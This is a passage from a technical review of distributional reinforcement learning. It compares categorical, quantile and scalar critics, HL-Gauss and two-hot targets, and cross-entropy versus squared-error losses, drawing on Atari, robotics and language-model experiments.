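average = z_K − c[F(z₁) + F(z₂) + … + F(z_K₋₁)]

In the worked example, the new cumulative probabilities at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 1.95, so the new average return is 4 − 1.95 = 2.05. A gradient step moves each cumulative probability by the same fraction of its error, so it also moves the average by that fraction of its error, as the scalar learner does. The change spreads to other states through the same features and in the same proportions as it does for the scalar learner.

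The theorem requires the gradient to be taken with respect to the cumulative probabilities F. The return values must be evenly spaced and cover all possible returns. With uneven spacing, the gradient would correct F faster next to the wide gaps, and the averages would no longer match. The predicted probabilities must also sum to 1 in every state, though some may be negative because the weighted sums that produce them can fall below zero.

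Taking the gradient of the same distance with respect to the individual probabilities breaks the equivalence, even in a table. Lyle and colleagues give an example with return values 0, 1 and 2. The prediction gives each a probability of one third, while the target gives one half to 0 and one half to 2. Both have an average of 1, so the scalar learner's estimate doesn't change. A gradient step of size α on the probabilities lowers only the middle one, giving 1/3, 1/3 − α/3 and 1/3. These no longer sum to 1, and the predicted average drops to 1 − α/3. In the worked example above, the same kind of step produces probabilities that sum to 1.2. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an average of 2.125 instead of 2.05.

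Gradients on the probabilities also make learning slower. Raising the probability of one return value shifts the cumulative probability at every value above it, so the errors become linked. Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that this problem gets worse roughly with the square of the number of return values. Their algorithm is equivalent to taking gradients on cumulative probabilities, with the total fixed at 1. They proved that it learns the whole distribution from about as much data as ordinary linear learning needs for the average alone. But in the linear setting, learning the distribution doesn't improve the estimate of the average.

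If the probabilities don't have to sum to 1, the distribution might even do harm. Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation*, studied a linear learner that pays a penalty for totals other than 1 but can still produce them. They proved that it converges, but their bound on the error of its average is looser than the standard bound for a scalar learner. One constant in the bound equals the number of return values, where the scalar bound has 1. This is weak evidence of harm, because a looser bound doesn't imply a larger error, and Bellemare and colleagues themselves call the comparison slightly misleading. (The constant partly reflects their choice to let the grid get wider as they add return values.)

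### Which explanations survive

The equivalence rules out several explanations of the distributional gain, at least in their simplest form. Where it holds, the two learners' averages are equal on every stream of data, so they vary by the same amount from one stream to another. This contradicts the popular idea that learning a distribution gives less noisy estimates of the average. Both learners also rank the actions identically, so the distribution can't be helping the agent to identify the best one. Nor can it reduce chattering, the flipping between policies, as C51's inventors hoped, because both learners' preferred actions flip at the same moments.

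All of this assumes that the agent ignores the spread of its predictions when it acts, and that it learns with a mixture update or its gradient equivalent. C51 does not learn this way. It has a softmax output and trains on cross-entropy, not on the Cramér distance. The softmax takes the network's score for each return value, exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1.

In the worked example, suppose a table stores the scores, and they currently give a probability of 0.001 to each of the values 1, 2 and 3, with the rest split evenly between 0 and 4. (A softmax can't output exactly zero.) A cross-entropy step changes each score by the step size times the difference between the target probability and the predicted one. The scores for 0 and 4 fall equally, and the middle values have too little probability for their higher scores to move the average noticeably yet. After one step of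 size 0.2 the average is still 2.00, while the scalar learner has reached 2.05. The softmax learner is slower here and could be faster with other predictions, but either way the two learners are no longer equivalent, even in a table.

C51 minimises cross-entropy, which for a fixed target is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Theory for this loss came much later. In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kastner, Rowland and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier analyses had used a Cramér loss because it is simpler. They proved that a modified version of C51 converges, and compared the variance of its estimates with that of classical learning.

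The result also doesn't cover quantile critics, because their projection can change the average. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) found that they can estimate averages more accurately than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even when the values are stored in a table.

The equivalence also fails for neural networks, even with a Cramér loss. Lyle and colleagues constructed a small example with return values −1, 0 and 1, in which each cumulative probability is an S-shaped function of its own weight times its own input. The prediction gives each value a probability of one third and the target is certain to be 0, so both averages are 0 and a scalar learner would not change its prediction. But one input is twice as large as the other, so one cumulative probability moves about four times as far, and the predicted average falls to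 about −0.05. This proves that the two kinds of critic can differ once the outputs are nonlinear, but it gives no reason to expect the distributional one to be better.

### Testing the theory on small tasks

Lyle and colleagues then ran agents in all three settings. The tabular test used a 12 × 12 grid, where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It compared ordinary Q-learning with two distributional agents that used the Cramér distance, one taking gradients with respect to cumulative probabilities and the other with respect to individual probabilities. The agents started with the same predictions and random seed, but each chose its own path. As the theory implies, the agent with cumulative gradients performed identically to Q-learning. The agent with gradients on individual probabilities did better on some seeds and worse on others. On a task with just three states, averaged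 over five runs, it started well but then took poor routes more often than the others. Its predictions on that task included negative probabilities and did not sum to 1.

For the linear setting, Lyle and colleagues used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, the two-jointed pendulum. They built linear versions of the agents DQN, C51 and S51. S51, from the 2019 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, replaces C51's softmax and cross-entropy with linear outputs and the Cramér distance. The linear agents used Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies across the range of possible states. Lyle and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each agent.

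On CartPole with 624 features, more than enough to represent the returns well, DQN learned faster than both C51 and the S51 variant with cumulative gradients. S51 with gradients on probabilities was far behind. The differences were larger on Acrobot. The distributional agents did poorly with fewer features, whereas DQN could still learn CartPole with 80 features.

In theory, S51 with cumulative gradients should match DQN, but it didn't. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to S51's starting weights, which don't make the predicted probabilities sum to 1. That is plausible, since the theorem needs this condition, but they didn't report a run with the starting weights corrected. C51's result is more informative about the 2017 conjectures. The linear C51 kept its softmax and cross-entropy loss but still learned more slowly than DQN. If cross-entropy makes learning easier, the benefit didn't appear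 on these two tasks when the features were fixed.

When Lyle and colleagues replaced the Fourier features with a two-layer neural network that learns its own features, C51 now generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers, together with the softmax. The experiment fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because the optimiser changed along with the features. DQN with a network often diverged on CartPole under plain gradient descent, so they switched all the agents to Adam. C51's advantage on Acrobot may also not be robust, since Obando-Ceron and Castro later found that adding C51's critic to DQN hurt performance on that task.

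S51 with a neural network struggled to match the other agents on CartPole and did far worse than them on Acrobot. It predicts probabilities for fixed return values, as C51 does, so predicting a distribution was not enough to produce C51's gain. S51 did much better when tested on five Atari games. It beat DQN's published scores and matched C51 in three of the five. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that noisy predictions account for part of the remaining gap. S51 gave a little probability to almost every return, because it can rule a return out only with an output very close to zero, whereas a softmax needs only a sufficiently negative score.

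## Whether the gain comes from the distribution or from the loss function

C51 changed both the critic's prediction and its loss. To learn which change raises scores, researchers need agents that make only one of them. S51 predicts a distribution without using cross-entropy, and with a neural network it did worse than C51 on small tasks. The opposite agent keeps C51's outputs and cross-entropy loss, but its training target is a single number, which researchers must first convert into probabilities.

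### From one number to a set of probabilities

In the earlier example, the next state's return is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The scalar target is 2.25, and the critic assigns probabilities to the return values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A one-hot target, like the labels used to train image classifiers, gives all the probability to one value. Here that means rounding the target from 2.25 to 2, the nearest value. A critic that learns from its own predictions passes these rounding errors back to earlier states, where they can build up.

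A two-hot target avoids the rounding by using C51's projection to split the probability between the two values nearest the single number. For 2.25, it assigns probability 0.75 to the value 2 and 0.25 to the value 3, so the average is exactly 2.25.

HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on the target and gives each return value the part of the curve that falls in its bin. If the bins have width w and centres zᵢ, and the curve has standard deviation σ, the target probabilities are

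mᵢ = [Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y)/σ)] / C

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and C is the share of the curve inside the grid, so that the probabilities sum to 1. A common choice for σ is three quarters of a bin width, or 0.75 in this example. The bin for the value 2 runs from 1.5 to 2.5. Its edges are 1 standard deviation below the target and 0.33 above it, so its probability is Φ(0.33) − Φ(−1) = 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47. The table gives the probabilities of the other bins, with C51's target for comparison.

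| Return value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| C51 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

The HL-Gauss and C51 rows both spread probability over several values, but only C51's spread depends on how much the return varies. Suppose the next state's return were certain to be 2.5 instead of equally likely to be 1 or 4. C51's target would narrow to probabilities of 0.75 on 2 and 0.25 on 3. The HL-Gauss target would not change, because the scalar target would still be 2.25 and the researcher sets σ by hand. Imani and White (2018), who introduced HL-Gauss in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, described the target distribution as "selected upfront, by us, rather than being learned".

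A trained HL-Gauss critic can still output a distribution wider than any single target. In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) proved that the best prediction under this loss is the distribution of the targets, blurred by the bell curve. In reinforcement learning the targets vary with the reward and the next state, so the critic's output reflects the randomness of the next step. When each target bootstraps from the next state's average, the output leaves out the randomness of later steps. Imani and colleagues also showed that sorting the curve into bins shifts the predicted average by at most half a bin width, provided the grid is wide enough.

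### The histogram loss in ordinary regression

Imani and White took the idea from distributional reinforcement learning and tested it on ordinary regression, where each input has a fixed correct answer. In their main task, a network predicted a CT image's position in the body from 385 measurements. They changed only the network's output layer and loss. The table gives the average absolute error on new images over five runs.

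| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.191 |
| Squared error with a softmax output | 0.127 |
| Mixture density network | 0.180 |
| One-hot | 0.280 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.090 |

A mixture density network predicts a weighted sum of bell curves and learns their widths from the data. It barely improved on squared error, while HL-Gauss, whose width Imani and White chose in advance, halved the error. The gain evidently didn't come from learning the true spread of the answers. Having 100 outputs wasn't enough either. When they gave the squared-error network 100 separate outputs and picked the best one using the test data, its error was still 0.184.

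HL-Gauss also did much better than squared error at predicting bicycle rentals and slightly better at predicting songs' release years. The one-hot version did worse than squared error on the CT data, and Imani and colleagues later found that rounding caused most of the gap between the one-hot version and HL-Gauss.

In the later study, the mixture density network did worse than HL-Gauss on all four datasets. Softmax outputs with squared error came close to HL-Gauss on the CT data (0.105 against 0.098) but trailed on the other three. Imani and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from easier optimisation, not from the extra information in a distribution. However, these regression tasks have no policy, and their targets don't change as the network learns.

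### Atari scores without a return distribution

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, made the comparison missing from the C51 experiments. They trained DQN on 60 Atari games with four kinds of critic: squared error, two-hot, HL-Gauss and C51. Every agent used Adam and trained for 200 million frames, with five seeds per game.

HL-Gauss had the highest interquartile mean score, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. It beat squared error in about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10% in half of them. HL-Gauss and C51 have the same kind of output and the same loss, and differ only in their targets, which ignore the return distribution in HL-Gauss. An agent can evidently get all of C51's gain over squared error without the distribution, though the distribution may still have contributed to C51's scores.

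Farebrother and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy may matter more to C51's success than modelling the distribution of returns does. But cross-entropy can't be the full explanation, because the two-hot critic also used it and did worse than squared error. That result was awkward because several leading agents had already adopted two-hot targets without much analysis, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games.

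Farebrother and colleagues suspect that two-hot fails because, unlike HL-Gauss and C51, it doesn't spread enough probability to neighbouring return values. If so, the return distribution may help C51 mainly by blurring its targets, and a bell curve of fixed width blurs them at least as well. This would fit their finding that C51 did worse than training with squared error when they made the games deterministic. With less randomness the return distributions are narrower, so C51's targets look more like two-hot ones.

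Farebrother and colleagues also varied the amount of blur, σ, on 13 games. Many values of σ beat two-hot, so the method did not rely on one particular setting. The best σ did not depend on the number of bins. They infer that blurring both prevents overfitting and lets the critic share what it learns across a certain range of returns.

When Farebrother and colleagues gave DQN softmax outputs but trained their average with squared error, the agent did no better than ordinary DQN. In the 2018 CT experiment, adding a softmax to squared error had produced more than half of HL-Gauss's improvement, so that part of the regression result did not carry over to Atari.

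C51 and two-hot used a learning rate four times as high as DQN's. These were the usual settings for C51 and DQN, but the difference could explain some of C51's lead over squared error. It can't explain C51's lead over two-hot, because those two critics used the same settings.

When the agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded play on 17 games, HL-Gauss again scored above C51, and both scored above squared error. The agents trained with squared error got worse as training went on, while those trained with HL-Gauss and C51 stayed mostly stable.

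### Larger networks and other tasks

Larger networks usually improve language models, but they often make agents with learned critics worse. Farebrother and colleagues tested whether HL-Gauss changes this.

One set of experiments used agents with a mixture of experts, a network in which several copies of a layer share the work. The agents had one, two, four or eight experts and trained on 20 Atari games, with five seeds per game. Agents trained with HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than those trained with squared error at every number of experts, and HL-Gauss with one expert beat squared error with any number. The advantage did not grow with the number of experts, so these experiments are evidence that HL-Gauss helps but not that it makes scaling easier.

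The experiments with ResNets, a family of deep image-processing networks, are better evidence about scaling. One agent learned 63 variants of the game Asteroids. Its scores fell sharply with squared error once the network grew beyond 18 layers, but with HL-Gauss they kept rising slightly up to 101 layers and 44 million parameters. HL-Gauss also beat squared error at every network size on 29 variants of Space Invaders.

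In a third experiment, one network learned 40 different Atari games from recorded play. With squared error, performance stopped improving beyond 34 layers, while with HL-Gauss it kept improving up to 101 layers and was about 45% above the best earlier result with a network of that size. That earlier agent used C51, so HL-Gauss also scaled better than a critic that predicts the distribution of returns. Each configuration was run with only one seed because the runs took so much compute.

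Across these multi-task experiments, Farebrother and colleagues report that HL-Gauss scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as squared error with the largest networks. On Asteroids, squared error did better with a smaller network than with the largest, so the ratio for that game overstates what a researcher would gain by changing the loss.

In the robotics test, a simulated arm had to pick up 17 kinds of kitchen object. The critic was a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 60 million parameters, and it learned from 500,000 recorded attempts. Its peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. HL-Gauss also did better on the word game Wordle. In chess, a network trained to copy the Stockfish program's evaluations solved more puzzles with HL-Gauss than with one-hot targets.

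Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, tested the loss in a different kind of agent. Their algorithm, REPPO, controls simulated robots and learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. When they removed its main components one at a time, performance clearly fell without the HL-Gauss loss, whether each update used 131,072 steps of experience or 32,768. The limit on how far the policy can change in one update mattered more, since removing it was the only change that made REPPO worse than PPO. Voelcker and colleagues say that C51 "could easily work as well", but they didn't test it, so REPPO is evidence for categorical critics in general, not for HL-Gauss over C51.

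### Changing only the critic of a language model

*Start Classifying* (August 2026) made the same comparison with a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on maths with PPO, changing only the critic. It tested the model on five sets of competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy over 256 attempts at each problem, and pass@256, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

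| Critic | Average accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two-bin | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

The two-bin critic predicts the probability that the answer will be right and trains on cross-entropy. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, this probability fully describes the return distribution. The two-bin critic therefore made both of C51's changes, yet the model's average accuracy was slightly lower than with squared error. Pass@256 rose by 7 points, so the critic may have helped the model keep rare correct solutions to hard problems. Of the other three critics, which all used 101 bins, only those with two-hot and HL-Gauss targets raised average accuracy.

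The ranking of the targets is less certain than it looks. With the paper's settings, the critic's target is the final reward, 0 or 1, and both numbers lie very close to the centre of a bin. By our calculation, a two-hot target puts about 92% of its probability in the bin used for a one-hot target. So the two critics had almost identical targets, yet their average accuracies differ by 2.7 points, nearly as much as HL-Gauss's 2.9-point lead over squared error. The table has no error bars, and a gap this large between such similar methods suggests that results could vary a lot by chance between training runs.

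HL-Gauss's lead over squared error has more support, because it recurred in other experiments, though no gain was large. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, average accuracy was 15.33% with squared error and 17.18% with HL-Gauss, which did better on all five tests. Accuracy also rose from 37.45% to 39.15% on maths problems where the model could run code, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on questions that required searching for information.

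The gain also depended on the width of the target. Average accuracy was 18.74% with σ at 0.75 bin widths, 17.00% at one bin width and 16.48% at two. Both wider settings scored below two-hot, whereas a wide range of widths had beaten it on Atari. Anyone who uses HL-Gauss for a new task may have to tune σ.

*Start Classifying* also measured how accurate the critics were. A critic is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the partial answers it gives a 30% chance of success do succeed. To estimate the true chances, the researchers had the model complete each partial answer 256 times. On 7,680 partial answers to problems from AIME 2024, HL-Gauss had a Brier score (the average squared error of a predicted probability) 19.4% lower than the squared-error critic's. Its average calibration error was 18.4% lower, and its worst calibration error 27.9% lower. The largest improvement was on partial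 answers that would probably fail, where the Brier score was 0.296 for the squared-error critic and 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

With rewards of 0 and 1, squared-error training minimises the Brier score directly. HL-Gauss therefore beat the squared-error critic on the measure that critic was trained to minimise. Since both critics pass only one number to the policy, this is good evidence that the benefit comes from better training and not from extra information.

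The critic's prediction affects the size of each update through the advantage, which is the final reward minus that prediction. If the critic predicts a 60% chance of success, a right answer has an advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. A critic that overestimates the chance of success therefore makes the advantage too small for right answers and too negative for wrong ones. The table gives the average advantages on AIME 2024 problems at an early and a late stage of training.

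| Critic | Training step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30 | +0.777 | −0.104 |
| Squared error | 300 | +0.227 | −0.597 |
| HL-Gauss | 30 | +0.670 | −0.226 |
| HL-Gauss | 300 | +0.458 | −0.466 |

*Start Classifying* treats the near-equal penalty and credit for HL-Gauss at step 300 as a sign of a healthier critic. But if the critic is right on average, the advantages over all answers average to zero, so the penalty and credit should be equal only when half the answers are right. If a third are right, the average penalty should be half the average credit. The late squared-error figures would be correct only if about 72% of the answers were right. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 34%, although the advantage figures leave out problems that it always or never solved. The squared-error critic was probably far too optimistic by then, and the HL-Gauss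 critic may also have been somewhat too optimistic.

### Choosing the range of returns

A categorical critic needs a range that covers the possible returns, because cutting off part of the target shifts its average. But if the range is too wide, a fixed number of bins means each bin is wider, and the targets for similar returns become hard to tell apart.

For maths problems with rewards of 0 and 1, *Start Classifying* used a range from −0.1 to 1.1. With a range from 0 to 1, half of the bell curve centred on each reward would have fallen outside. REPPO sets the range automatically by dividing the lowest and highest rewards by 1 − γ. This covers every possible return but may leave many bins unused, because few policies earn the maximum reward at every step.

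Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn the range instead. They proved an upper bound on the critic's squared error that gets tighter as the range shrinks, as long as the range still contains the target distribution. Their method, DySEL, minimises

α max(|v_min|, |v_max|) + (1/α) × cross-entropy

while keeping almost all of each bell curve inside the range from v_min to v_max. The constant α sets how strongly the method favours a narrow range. Without this penalty the range grew without limit. The agent had found a way to cheat, because if the bins are wide enough, every target falls in the same one and the critic can predict it perfectly.

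Chang and colleagues compared DySEL with ordinary HL-Gauss and with squared error, using TD3 agents on 11 simulated-robot tasks with ten seeds each. Ordinary HL-Gauss had 128 bins between −100 and 100, so each bin was about 1.6 wide. DySEL matched it on most tasks and did clearly better on some tasks with a humanoid robot. On several tasks the best range grew during training as the policy improved, so no fixed range suited the whole run. DySEL still needs tuning, since the best α also varied between tasks.

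Neither form of HL-Gauss clearly beat squared error on two of the tasks, turning an object with a finger and making a one-legged robot stand. Chang and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy loss is the cause. On the finger task, the range was probably also part of the problem, because ordinary HL-Gauss improved when they gave it the range that DySEL had learned. These results weaken the claim that cross-entropy can safely replace squared error on every task. They also make critics harder to compare, because whether a categorical critic does better can depend on how well its range fits the task.

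### Quantile critics gain without cross-entropy

QR-DQN and IQN had higher median Atari scores than C51, even though their quantile critics train on the quantile loss rather than cross-entropy. This suggests that cross-entropy is not the only source of the distributional gain. Farebrother and colleagues did not include a quantile critic in their comparison, so their results can't explain these scores.

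Quantile critics don't isolate the effect of the distribution, because they change both the prediction and the loss. The quantile loss limits how strongly distant targets affect each update, which could make learning steadier even if predicting the distribution didn't help. IQN's advantage didn't extend to the simulated robots that Ding and colleagues tested.

An experiment like the one with HL-Gauss could separate the effect of the distribution from that of the loss. Researchers would train a quantile critic as usual, but average the next state's outputs into a single number before computing the target. This would remove only the information about later randomness, leaving the loss and the number of outputs the same. If the agent kept its high scores, the quantile loss would be the likely cause, whereas a drop in scores would indicate that the distribution matters.

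Theoretical work also suggests that learning the distribution can help. Quantile learning's advantage in estimating averages, for example, can appear even when values are stored in a table, with no network to optimise. Other theorists have proved that distributional methods can need less data in some settings. Farebrother and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict this work, because the statistical benefits it describes don't depend on cross-entropy or categorical outputs. The loss function and the distribution could both help. The Atari results show that a categorical critic can match C51 without learning the return distribution, but they leave open whether other critics benefit from learning it.

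## How classification losses make value learning easier to optimise

Cross-entropy can raise scores even when the critic's target is a single number, so part of its benefit must come from how the network trains. The usual explanation is that squared error makes each update proportional to the error, while cross-entropy puts a fixed limit on the size of the update. This could matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the targets are noisy and keep changing.

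### The gradients of the two losses

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each output changes, and training moves the outputs in the opposite direction. For a scalar critic with prediction Q, target y and loss ½(Q − y)², the gradient is the error, Q − y.

A categorical critic outputs a score lᵢ, called a logit, for each return value, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ. A small increase in lᵢ raises log pᵢ at the rate 1 − pᵢ and lowers the log of every other probability at the rate pᵢ. The target probabilities mᵢ sum to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy −Σⱼ mⱼ log pⱼ simplifies to

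∂L/∂lᵢ = pᵢ − mᵢ

Each of these differences lies between −1 and 1. The length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared components) is at most √2, which it reaches only when the prediction and the target each put all their probability in one bin and the bins differ.

Suppose a critic has learned to predict 10 and the target jumps to 100. The categorical critic's return values are the integers from 0 to 110, and it trains on HL-Gauss targets with σ equal to 0.75 bin widths. The table compares this jump with a small move to 11.

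| Loss | Gradient, target 11 | Gradient, target 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Squared error, returns divided by 110 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 90 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.8 |

The cross-entropy gradient would also be 0.84 if the target jumped to 60, because the old and new targets would again share almost no bins.

The middle row suggests that the limit itself isn't the main advantage. A scalar critic that divides its returns by the width of the categorical critic's range also has small gradients, but its gradient for the large error is still 90 times its gradient for the small one. With a learning rate low enough to handle the large error safely, the critic barely responds to small errors, while at a higher rate one surprising target can produce a huge update.

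The Adam optimiser reduces this problem by dividing each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. By our calculation, if a gradient had been steady at 1 and then rose to 90 for one update, Adam's next step (with its usual settings) would be only about three times the normal size. But the running measure falls slowly, so after the spike had passed, Adam's steps would stay below half their normal size for about a thousand updates.

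### From gradients to curvature

*XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Curvature matters because gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A learning rate of 0.01 removes all the error in the steep direction in one step, but only 1% of the remaining error per step in the flat direction, where halving the error takes 69 steps. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes the weights diverge in the steep direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is called the condition number.

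The curvature of a critic's loss has two parts. One comes from the loss function and the slopes of the network's outputs. The other is the network's own curvature multiplied by the loss's gradient with respect to those outputs. With squared error, this multiplier is the error, so a large error makes the loss more sharply curved. With cross-entropy, the multipliers are the differences pᵢ − mᵢ between predicted and target probabilities, whose absolute values sum to at most 2.

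Palenicek and colleagues used this to prove that, for cross-entropy,

condition number ≤ (4λ + K² + ε)/ε

Here λ is the largest curvature of any single output, and K limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. The proof assumes that both are finite and that the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, of strength 2λ + ε. This penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, which keeps the smallest curvature above zero.

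The bound doesn't apply to XQC, the agent Palenicek and colleagues built, because XQC uses no weight decay and its measured curvature was sometimes negative. They present the result as intuition for what they measured. They also proved that squared error has no such bound, but only because they allowed errors of any size. If no error exceeds E, the same argument gives a bound of (2Eλ + K² + ε)/ε, which equals the cross-entropy bound when E is 2. In theory, then, a scalar critic with small enough errors has an equally good guarantee.

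Their other bound limits the size of each update relative to the weights. XQC's normalisation layers make its outputs independent of the overall scale of the weights, so a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. XQC therefore rescales each layer's weights to a fixed length after every step. For weights of length C and a learning rate η, the relative update is at most √2ηK/C. This bound holds for plain gradient steps, but XQC trains with Adam.

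### What XQC measured

Palenicek and colleagues measured the curvature of 12 critics on Dog-trot, a hard task with a simulated dog. The critics covered every combination of two losses (cross-entropy and squared error), three normalisation options (batch, layer or none), and weight rescaling switched on or off. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread across a batch of examples, while layer normalisation uses the average and spread across the units of a layer for one example. The researchers trained each critic for a million steps with five seeds and measured its curvature at 20 points during training.

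Cross-entropy, batch normalisation and weight rescaling each lowered the condition number, and together they made it orders of magnitude smaller than in the baseline critics. Designs with lower condition numbers also tended to have higher returns. This is a correlation across 12 designs on one task, and a design could lower the condition number but improve returns for some other reason.

The evidence on gradients is broader, covering 55 simulated-control tasks. When Palenicek and colleagues trained XQC with a squared-error loss, its gradients grew about tenfold during training, while with cross-entropy they stayed almost constant. The squared-error version also scored clearly lower. However, XQC's critic follows C51, so changing the loss also removed the return distribution. The full XQC matched SimBa-V2, one of the best agents on these tasks, with about 4.5 times fewer parameters and a fifth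 of the computation.

### Does the return distribution itself smooth training?

*How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (Sun, Jiang and Kong, 2022) studies a critic that applies a softmax to weighted sums of fixed features. Sun, Jiang and Kong proved that the critic's loss is convex and that the size of its gradient is bounded. They also proved that if one of the critic's n training examples changes, its expected loss after T steps changes by at most 4kT/n, where k is the number of return values. This stability guarantee is weak in practice. With 51 return values and a million examples, the bound is about 2 after 10,000 steps, while a critic that gives every return value equal probability has a loss of only about 3.9.

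All of this would hold for HL-Gauss too, because it depends on the loss and not on where the target probabilities come from. Sun and colleagues' other theorem concerns the distribution itself. They split the target into a spike at the average return and a remainder describing the spread. Training on the spike alone takes a number of steps proportional to 1/τ⁴ to bring the gradient below a small threshold τ. Adding the remainder reduces this to 1/τ², provided the critic can fit the remainder closely enough. Halving the threshold then takes four times as many steps instead of 16. If the critic fits the remainder badly, training may never reach the threshold.

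In the theorem, the "classical RL" baseline trains on the spike but still uses cross-entropy. The theorem therefore compares a one-hot target with a spread-out one and does not involve squared error. The proof borrows from the theory of label smoothing, where image classifiers train on deliberately blurred labels. The result supports the suspicion that C51 gains from blurred targets.

Sun and colleagues then compared a scalar critic with C51 and IQN critics on eight simulated-robot tasks, with five seeds each. Both distributional critics had much smaller gradients on all eight tasks. IQN also earned higher returns on all eight, but C51 did worse than the scalar critic on three (Humanoid, Walker2d and Reacher), so small gradients were not enough to raise returns. Sun and colleagues suggest that C51 fits the return distributions badly on those three tasks, though they could not measure the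 fit directly.

### Testing the explanations in ordinary regression

The effect of the loss is easier to isolate in ordinary regression. Imani and colleagues first trained a network to learn the curve sin(αx) + β from 500 points, using either squared error or HL-Gauss. They varied the frequency α and the offset β, and chose the best learning rate for each loss from a wide range. The network learned more slowly at high frequencies with both losses, but the slowdown was much larger with squared error. Raising the offset from 0 to 10 also slowed learning with squared error but had no effect with HL-Gauss. Subtracting the average target easily removes a fixed offset, but this is harder for a critic because its average target keeps changing as the policy improves.

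They then tested simpler remedies on real data, including the CT images from the earlier study. The table gives average absolute errors on the training and test images, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error on the test images, which penalises large mistakes more.

| Training method | Training error | Test error | Test RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| Squared error, noise added to targets | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.311 |
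| Squared error, gradient clipping | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| Absolute error | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.389 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.274 |

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, closed about a third of the gap in test error between squared error and HL-Gauss. Training on absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers, closed less of the gap.

The training errors are good evidence for the optimisation explanation. HL-Gauss fitted the training images more than twice as closely as squared error did, so its advantage didn't come only from generalising better to new images. In 2018, Imani and White had similarly attributed the gain to smoother gradients and fewer training steps.

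HL-Gauss did less well on RMS error, where clipped squared error did best, although HL-Gauss's result is very uncertain (0.274 ± 0.090). RMS error matters for critics because the average return is the prediction that minimises squared error. Imani and colleagues focused on absolute error because it varied less between runs.

### Noisy and moving targets

Farebrother and colleagues looked for the features of reinforcement learning that make cross-entropy useful. They first added random noise to the rewards in recorded Atari games, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum of 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As the noise increased, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. But because the noise is never negative, it also raises the average reward. At the highest setting it adds an average of 0.5 per step, which can raise the return by as much as 50 with the usual discount factor of 0.99. The test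 therefore combines noise with an offset, and an offset alone slowed learning with squared error in the sine experiment.

Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss beat squared error in their main Atari experiments. These used sticky actions, which means that 25% of the time the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. When they switched sticky actions off, which made the games deterministic, the two losses performed about equally well across 60 games.

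The preprint's chart caption and main text give opposite accounts of this result. According to the caption, HL-Gauss beats squared error only in deterministic games. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because HL-Gauss's lead in the main experiments came from games with sticky actions. In the abstract of the conference version, Farebrother and colleagues again list noisy targets among the problems that cross-entropy reduces, which fits the main text.

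To study moving targets, Farebrother and colleagues trained networks to predict an artificial number for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The number was a rapidly varying function of the image plus an offset, which rose in stages from 0 to 32 to imitate how a critic's returns grow as the policy improves. Networks trained with cross-entropy kept more of their ability to learn new targets. However, every target rose by the same amount, so a scalar network that subtracted the current average, which they didn't test, might have coped equally well.

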